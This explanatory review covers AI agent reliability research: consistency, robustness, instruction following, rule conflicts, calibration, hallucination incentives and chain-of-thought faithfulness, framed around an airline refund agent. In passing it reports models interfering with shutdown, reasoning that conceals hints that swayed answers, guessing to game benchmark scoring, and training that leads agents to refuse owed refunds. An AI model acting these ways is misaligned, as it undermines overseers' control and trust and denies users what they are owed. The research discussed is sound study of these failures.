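The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service and has agents change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

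The researchers planned to have each agent attempt every task five times at temperature zero, so that any variation would come from sources other than sampling. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names.

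Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

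Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the newest scores. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than 10 of the other 14, because it fails regularly and repeated failures on the same task count as consistent outcomes.

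The tracker also lists two corrections to earlier results. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task a score of 0 if its runs disagreed at all, even if four out of five succeeded. Agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on websites with copies of the benchmark. The general trend remained after the researchers fixed both problems.

The pages for individual models show more encouraging results on the airline tasks. The table draws on Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Its last two columns are calculated from the scores, which are consistent with three runs of each task rather than the planned five.

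| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 of 26 |

Over two years, the number of tasks with inconsistent outcomes fell only from seven to five, while the pass^3 score rose from at most 12% to at least 69%. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so their main finding is about how consistent agents are. It doesn't mean that agents have become only slightly more dependable at getting refunds right. An airline choosing an agent would care more about pass^3, but it would also notice that GPT-5.5 still gave mixed results on roughly one task in five.

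### Rewording, faults and broken rules

On the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Rewording the request lowered accuracy more, with agents keeping between 76% and 96%. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a reworded request is an easier problem than a broken tool. This might be because a failed tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while an agent that misreads a request gets no such signal.

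On the airline tasks alone, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy when the tasks were reworded, while GPT-5.2 lost 13%. Claude 3 Haiku also scored 1, meaning no loss, but this means little for an agent that fails four in five tasks. The ratio compares average accuracy, so an agent could score 1 while succeeding on different tasks under each wording.

A smaller study, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), tested heavier rewording on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Some versions only swapped in synonyms, reordered the request or changed its date format, while others added irrelevant details or had the user correct themselves halfway through. For agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording (5 failures in 160 runs) to 88.1% with the most heavily changed wording (19 failures in 160).

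Gupta also compared kinds of fault. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when tools timed out and in 93.75% when a service refused them for sending too many requests. Some gave up after such a refusal instead of waiting. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because each figure comes from 80 runs and they differ by four failures. Gupta advises expecting 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. This advice goes well beyond the data, which cover two old models and invented tasks.

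Newer models broke far fewer rules. In the airline tests, the judge found violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs, 5% of GPT-5.2's and 6% of GPT-5.5's. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, but at least one of GPT-5.5's must have been of high severity, because their average weight was 0.6 and a medium violation counts as 0.5. That would be enough to fail the airline's own test of the refund limit, which allows no breaches. The judge can be wrong, so the airline would want staff to check those runs.

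### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from capability. They accept that an agent that is always right would also be reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and that researchers will keep making the benchmarks harder.

If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its pass^k lies between $a^k$ and $a$. At 80% accuracy, pass^10 can be anywhere from 11% to 80%, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. At 99.9%, pass^10 is at least 99%, so measuring it separately adds little.

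The second half of the reply is weaker because the airline's refunds don't get harder every year, even if researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. For a fixed job like this one, better models may eventually make most consistency testing unnecessary. Robustness tests would still be useful, since high accuracy on the original wording wouldn't establish that the agent handles other wordings or broken tools.

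The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is useless, and an agent that can try several routes may get round an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The researchers answer that users can drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with their goals. This seems right, though it makes the overall score less meaningful, since that score gives consistency the same weight for every kind of work. The airline would want the same refund for the same facts every time, but it probably wouldn't mind whether the agent looked up the booking or the fare rule first.

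### More runs or more tasks

Repeating the same tasks many times produces a lot of data, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error. Suppose a tester draws $M$ tasks at random, runs each one $N$ times and averages the results. The variance of that average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

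where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks. The first term reflects the luck of which tasks the tester drew, and the second reflects the luck of individual runs. Extra runs shrink only the second term, whereas extra tasks shrink both.

In a simulation, Milletarì and Kundu gave 20 tasks random success probabilities and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points and a range for the true rate of 43% to 53%, instead of 34% to 63%. More runs of the same 20 tasks could not have reduced the standard error below about 7 points. By the same method, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% on 26 airline tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points, if we treat those tasks as a random sample of a wider set.

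The formula also assumes that the tasks resemble the ones the agent will meet. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, and that the first makes up three quarters of all requests. Its average success rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35$$

If the second task made up three quarters instead, the same agent would average 65%. Running both tasks more times would make the average more precise but would not correct for using the wrong mix. Testers should also compute pass^k for each task before averaging. For the original mix, this gives the correct pass^5 of about 8%, whereas raising the average of 35% to the fifth power gives 0.5%.

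Repeated runs are still needed to tell whether an agent is steady, because a single run of each task can't distinguish the two booking agents at the start of this section. They can also show how a change to a model affects its performance. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters before and after further training on business tasks. In the banking scenario, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, although the rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Across all five scenarios, the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, while pass^k rose, so the training mostly made the model steadier at tasks it could already do.

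### From a benchmark to an airline

Newer models have since overtaken all those tested in these experiments. The computer-use study tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5 and some smaller models, and Princeton's latest results stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Given how much pass^3 rose on the airline tasks, current models would very likely do better. The old scores therefore shouldn't be used to estimate what an agent can do today, though the same methods can be used to test newer models.

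Some differences between a benchmark and real use remain even with better models. Rabanser and colleagues tested one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that another might give quite different results. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. They chose how often their tools failed, so the rate may not match that of a real airline booking system. A fixed set of tasks can't show what happens when an airline changes its fare rules or a supplier updates the model, so they recommend repeating the tests at intervals.

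The largest gap is the missing operational profile. The 26 airline tasks are those left after researchers removed the faulty ones, and nobody chose them to match the requests an airline receives. They may be harder than a typical seat change, in which case the benchmark understates how well an agent would usually do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer to agents, partly because agents face an open-ended range of requests. That is true of a general assistant that browses the web, but an airline can sample real requests from its own logs.

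The airline's first two requirements need different samples. To check that at most one request in 200 goes wrong, it should test as many different requests as it can, once each. To check that all eight rewordings of a request succeed for at least 95 requests in 100, it needs repeated runs. If every request were equally difficult, the agent would have to succeed on 99.4% of individual attempts to meet this second requirement. A 95% success rate would be enough if the failures were all in a few kinds of request, and the airline would then know which kinds to send to staff.

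## What tests of instructions and limits show

When the Princeton group tested agents on airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. An agent that breaks a rule may have misread it, lost track of it among many others or late in a long conversation, or given in to a passenger who wanted something else. Counting violations doesn't distinguish these causes, but other experiments test them separately, mostly with simulated users who aren't trying to trick the model.

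### Constraints that models haven't practised

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models had become good at these 25 constraints but not equally good at others. The researchers wrote 58 new kinds, such as writing two statements for every question, and attached them to 300 requests from real users to make a benchmark called IFBench. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

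Scores have risen since then, but unevenly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, put Grok 4.3 first in mid-2026 with 83.3%. Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, reports 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 54% to 59% for the leading Claude models. Ai2 also notes that the ranking differs from that for general ability, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model follows instructions most exactly.

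*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 successor, shows that the scope of a constraint matters too. It tested 17 models on drafting documents, with some constraints applying to one section ("write this part in German") and others to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on section constraints and 0.71 on whole-text ones, although the whole-text tasks had far fewer constraints. The much weaker GPT-5 nano also averaged 0.71 on whole texts, and no model exceeded 0.85 on any set of whole-text tasks. Marking error could explain part of the shortfall, because a language model judged some of the constraints and its judgments agreed only moderately well with those of human markers. The airline's refund limit resembles the harder, whole-text kind because it applies to a whole conversation, though drafting a document is a rather distant comparison.

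### Many instructions at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At 500, even the best model included 68% of them. A review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes three patterns of decline. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, and GPT-4o declined exponentially.

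Those results went out of date within a year. In May 2026 Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models did about as well as before, but newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit some at around 750. Arize concludes that developers can now write much longer instructions, but acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following rules. A rule such as "refund this fare only if the airline cancelled the flight or the passenger is insured" also requires the agent to work out whether the condition holds.

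An agent can also follow most of its rules and still rarely give a fully correct answer. If it follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them only about 45% of the time. At 95% per rule, the figure is under 2%. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Eliav in which five models produced almost no fully compliant answers once they had 80 rules, however Eliav formatted the list. In *AGENTIF*, a 2025 benchmark built from real agents' instructions, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Current models would probably do better, but the word-inclusion test doesn't show how much better.

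Here too, the score depends on how the responses are checked. In another experiment that Kutomanov reviews, by Harada and colleagues, models received ten instructions at once. The score was 0.657 when a judge model checked the responses and 0.213 when a program checked them against the same requirements.

### Long conversations

Users rarely state everything in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or querying a database, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message, so the splitting itself did little harm.

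They ran each instruction ten times in each setting, which let them separate best-case ability from variability. If $S$ is the set of scores for one instruction,

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best-case ability $A$ fell by 16%, while the gap $U$ between good and bad runs rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did varied greatly from run to run. They tended to propose an answer before they had all the facts and then to build on it after it had proved wrong. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points for the two models tested.

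Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. Laban's team found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on five models and found losses from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. They also replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a plain right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong, so deleting an agent's earlier replies isn't a safe general remedy.

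Models also follow standing instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly small open ones, on constraints they had to follow over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one constraint, by 38% with three given at the start, and by 63% when the user added constraints one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% respectively. The judge model wrongly failed about one in nine compliant answers, which would lower scores throughout but wouldn't by itself cause a decline.

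The decline doesn't seem to be inherent in language models. A method from *When Instructions Change* (2026) that tracks which instructions are still in force reduced Qwen3-32B's drop over 30 turns from 32.5 points to 3. Training in *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split-up tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### Users who change their minds

In the 2025 experiment, the user's goal stayed the same. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models with simulated users who revealed details late, revised them, or switched to a related task. Every conversation ended in a request with a known answer, so a program could check the model's response. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

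| What the user does | School maths | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0% | 80% |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0% | 76% |
| Revises details | 97.0% | 77% |
| Switches to a related task | 87.5% | 65% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% |

Performance fell most when users switched tasks, as when a passenger asks to move a flight, hears the price and decides to cancel instead. Restating the user's full current request at every turn raised accuracy on database queries after a switch from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%. The airline's harness could do something similar by showing the agent the current booking and request before each refund, although it would first have to identify the request correctly. GPT-5.5 lost only six points on software engineering tasks, so the effect depends heavily on the type of task.

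### When the passenger wants what the airline forbids

Operators put their standing rules in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested what happens when a user's request conflicts with one of these rules. Some simulated users openly asked the model to break the rule. Others made ordinary requests that happened to conflict with it, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the operator had banned the word "example". Across 32 model configurations, the models followed the operator's rule 84.6% of the time on average. They did worst on rules about which tools they could use. The refund limit is a related rule, since it restricts the amount that the agent may pass to a tool.

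That average includes weak models and openly defiant users, so it doesn't predict how a leading model would treat ordinary passengers. The differences between models are more informative. Of the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. An airline that switches models therefore needs to repeat its tests of the refund limit.

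Agents can also follow one rule while breaking another. In a test conversation in *MemComposer* (2026), a passenger with a basic economy ticket demands a full refund. The agent doesn't give one, but it twice offers a travel certificate that the policy doesn't allow. Refusing every request would also be wrong. In an airline task in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the passenger keeps asking for an exception to attend a social event. That reason doesn't qualify, but the agent still has to check the booking, because a business-class ticket or a purchase within the past 24 hours may allow cancellation.

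*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a customer who demands far more than the agent may pay. Promising the money counts as a wrong reply, as does falsely claiming to have passed the request to the finance department. In another task, the operator tells the agent never to admit that it has denied a refund and to say that finance is considering it, and the agent fails if it obeys. Most airlines should want an agent that refuses to lie to customers, even though it is slightly less controllable in the narrow sense of obeying its operator.

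If ten passengers an hour asked for refunds above the airline's €300 limit, an agent that obeyed the limit 99% of the time would break it about once every ten hours, so the airline would still need the refund tool itself to reject these refunds.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

The three main ways for operators to influence a model are writing instructions (prompting), training it further (fine-tuning) and altering its activations while it runs (steering). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these on two small Gemma 2 models and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, wasn't competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the autoencoder result. With a better procedure for choosing and labelling the features, it brought autoencoder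 steering close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. It didn't show that steering beats a well-written prompt.

Prompting doesn't change the model, and an operator can revise a prompt in a minute. Its main weakness is that instructions compete with one another and lose influence as a conversation continues. *DIAL* (2026) compares a prompt with a trained form of steering over ten turns. When the user gave the instruction only once, steering preserved more of the requested quality than the prompt did, though it weakened too. When the user repeated the instruction at every turn, combining the two methods worked best. Repeating the refund limit at every turn would cost the airline very little.

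Fine-tuning a model to follow constraints can make its answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for meeting checkable constraints, which raised its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6% but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In their example, a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe, while most models do the opposite. Goldstein and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding content as well. Similarly, an agent that the airline trained heavily on its refund limit might start refusing refunds that passengers are owed, so the tests should include valid claims just below the limit. The airline would also have to retrain the agent whenever the limit changed.

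Steering requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of most leading models don't give their customers. It can also damage other abilities, so *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) tests steered models on reasoning, arithmetic and long texts. In the experiments on conflicting instructions, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four conflicts, which is still far too low to protect a refund limit.

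### Stopping and correcting an agent

A stop instruction is the simplest case of control. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found in 2025 that several leading models sometimes carried on with a task and interfered with being shut down, even when explicitly told not to. A typed "stop" is just more text in the model's input, and the model may not obey it. A switch in the harness that lets staff block all further tool calls prevents the agent from acting, whatever text it produces. The airline's ten-second requirement should apply to this switch, and the airline should test it at many points in a conversation, including halfway through a rebooking.

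Models seem to adopt a corrected instruction more reliably than they keep following an old one. In the 50-turn experiment, replacing an old constraint with a new one returned accuracy to its first-turn level, though it then declined faster than before. GPT-5.5 lost only two or three points on maths and database queries when the user revised details. If the airline lowers its limit from €300 to €200, an agent that receives the new figure will probably apply it in most open conversations. That still falls short of the airline's requirement, and the harness must first deliver the new figure to every open conversation.

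### What scripted users leave out

Simulated users are more orderly than real ones. In the split-instruction tests, the user always eventually supplies everything the model needs, so Laban and Hayashi think their results probably understate the problem. Tack and colleagues allow only one change of intent per turn and grade only the final answer, so a mistake halfway through counts only if it affects the ending, even though a wrong refund at that point would already have cost the airline money. The tests of conflicting rules use a single user message. None of these experiments combines a vague request, a change of mind and a standing rule, although one difficult refund can easily involve all three.

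Real requests also come with conditions. In a retail case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer returning two orders wants each refund sent to the other order's payment method, but will accept the original methods if the shop doesn't allow that. The ordinary agent acts on the first preference, though the shop's policy forbids it, and ignores the alternative.

The scripts can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an airline test that an agent would fail by following the airline's policy. To pass, the agent must offer travel insurance after booking, but the policy permits this only at the time of booking.

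## What tests of stated confidence and visible reasoning show

Even an agent that follows its instructions closely will get some refunds wrong. Staff could catch many of these mistakes if they knew which refunds to check. An agent can state how sure it is of each decision, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested how much the stated confidence and the written reasoning reveal.

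### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. Suppose three agents each decide the same 1,000 refunds, and each gets 900 right:

| Agent | Stated confidence and outcomes | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 1,000 (900 correct) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
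| B | 99% on 800 (792 correct), 54% on 200 (108 correct) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| C | 100% on 800 (792 correct), 90% on 200 (108 correct) | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The scores use the formulas of Rabanser and colleagues. For calibration, a tester groups decisions by stated confidence. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ decisions, with average confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$, the score is

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

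To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Ties count as half in the table, so random confidence figures would score 0.5.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, so it would pass the airline's sixth requirement, which covers only calibration. But its confidence does not help staff choose which refunds to check. The airline should add a condition on discrimination, for example that the least confident fifth of decisions must contain at least 80% of the errors. Agent B would meet this condition, with 92 of its 100 errors in that fifth. The airline could correct agent C's overconfidence by reading its "90%" as 54%, but relabelling would not help staff find agent A's errors.

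The Princeton group found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it can hide this difference. Agent A would get 0.91 and agent B 0.94, so an accurate agent can score well with no discrimination.

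The researchers asked for confidence only after each task had ended, when an agent handling a refund would already have sent the money. They also found that including the benchmark tasks with faulty answer keys distorted the calibration results, making agents that had been confident and right look overconfident.

### Why models produce confident falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a two-part statistical explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They generously assume that this collection contains no errors.

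Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and errors, $\mathcal E$. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked evenly at random. A language model can be used to take this quiz by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

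Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items it gets wrong. The term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true total probability.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix. An error that the model accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The other kind of mistake is to reject valid statements. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gives the rejected statements as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. At most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of that probability can go to valid statements, so the rest goes to errors.

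Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A small $\delta$ is a kind of calibration, but it applies to the probabilities a model assigns to text, not to the confidence it states when asked.

Birthdays show the effect most clearly. Each person has 364 wrong dates, and no pattern helps a model find the right one if it never saw it. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some terms for sample size, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear often in the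 training data.

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The airline's agent uses tools to read the booking and the fare rules, so gaps in its training matter less for refunds than for questions such as whether a small partner airline carries cellos.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

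Later training reduces these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some survive because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

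Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, give zero for "I don't know", and state this rule in the question. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and the expected score is $4p-3$. Answering earns 0.6 points on average at 90% confidence and loses 0.6 at 60%.

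Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 30% chance on another 40:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 69 | −24 |
| Decline the 40 harder questions | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%, which is a worse result if measured by accuracy alone. When the question stated the scoring rule, the same check improved every model's score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points,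 so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Whether the remedy works

Changing the reward in training changes how often models guess. *KARL* (2026) reports that abstention disappeared when the reward depended only on whether an answer was right or wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model got full credit in training for expressing uncertainty. It then declined to answer 55% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

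Stating the rule in the prompt is less dependable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The threshold had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct. This failure may be specific to small models, since the four frontier models in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the threshold rose. Those models were still badly overconfident.

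Another objection, raised in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both bad incentives and missing knowledge but don't test experimentally how much each contributes. Xing, a critic quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, objects on commercial grounds that consumers want confident answers to any question, and that checking for uncertainty is worth its cost mainly in critical business systems. An agent that pays refunds seems closer to such a system than to a consumer product.

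The training results make the incentive explanation convincing as a partial explanation. The airline still shouldn't rely on a sentence about penalties in the prompt to control when its agent holds back. It can have the harness apply a threshold instead.

### Turning confidence into a decision

If the confidence figures are calibrated, the right threshold depends only on costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs the airline €120 on average, and a staff review costs €6 and always finds the right answer. Paying without review is cheaper when the confidence $p$ satisfies $(1-p) \times 120 < 6$, which means $p$ is above 95%. With agent B, the airline would pay 800 refunds automatically, eight of them wrong, and review the other 200, at a total cost of €2,160. With agent A, it would have to review all 1,000, at a cost of €6,000.

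Conformal methods set the threshold from past cases with known outcomes, so they don't need calibrated figures. One version takes $n$ past decisions and counts, for each possible threshold, how many the agent would have paid without review and got wrong. Call this count $w$. It can only fall as the threshold rises, and the method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{w+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

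The chance that the next request ends in a wrong, unreviewed refund is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible samples of past cases. The added 1 counts the new case as a failure. If the airline's limit is one in 200 and the sample has 1,999 decisions, at most nine of them may be wrong and unreviewed.

A better-known version produces a set of answers for each case and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The airline could let the agent act when the set contains only one decision and call staff otherwise.

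These guarantees hold for any model, but they can be useless in practice. Agent A's decisions all have the same confidence, so the only threshold that qualifies sends every refund to staff. The guarantees also apply only to the average over all requests. If the limit is one wrong payment per 200 requests and the agent pays half of the requests without review, up to 1% of those payments could be wrong, and the error rate could be even higher for refunds on complicated trips.

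The main assumption is that past and future cases are exchangeable, roughly meaning they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A snowstorm, a new fare rule or an updated model would break this assumption. Moon's study includes a related failure with a simpler kind of threshold. At 0.75, a threshold fitted on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than the plain "I abstain" instruction.

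### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. This text looks like an explanation, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they usually ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once with a planted hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

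In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% (cited in Young, 2026). In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the test on 12 open models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5% by a keyword count) than in their final answers (about 28.6%), so an auditor who reads only the final answers would miss many acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain, since different ways of classifying the same responses moved the overall figure by up to 12.9 percentage points.

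Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be useful for oversight even when it is incomplete. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but if using the hint takes several steps of calculation, the model has to write them down. Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested this on 11 models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). They measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, minus how often it picked the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required calculation, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed these harder hints too, but nearly always disclosed it.

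This supports reading an agent's reasoning to catch it carrying out a complicated plan. Reading the reasoning helps much less with an ordinary refund, where something as simple as a passenger's angry tone may have swayed the agent. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out steps they could have skipped, but they warn that this looks like a habit, which training against a monitor might remove.

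A more direct check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this for behaviour found in real conversations. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. Three tools that read a model's activations didn't help another model predict the results of such edits. The airline could use this method to check its fifth requirement. If the log lists a schedule change as the reason for a refund, engineers can delete the schedule change from a test copy of the booking and see whether the agent still issues the refund.

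### Logs and published documentation

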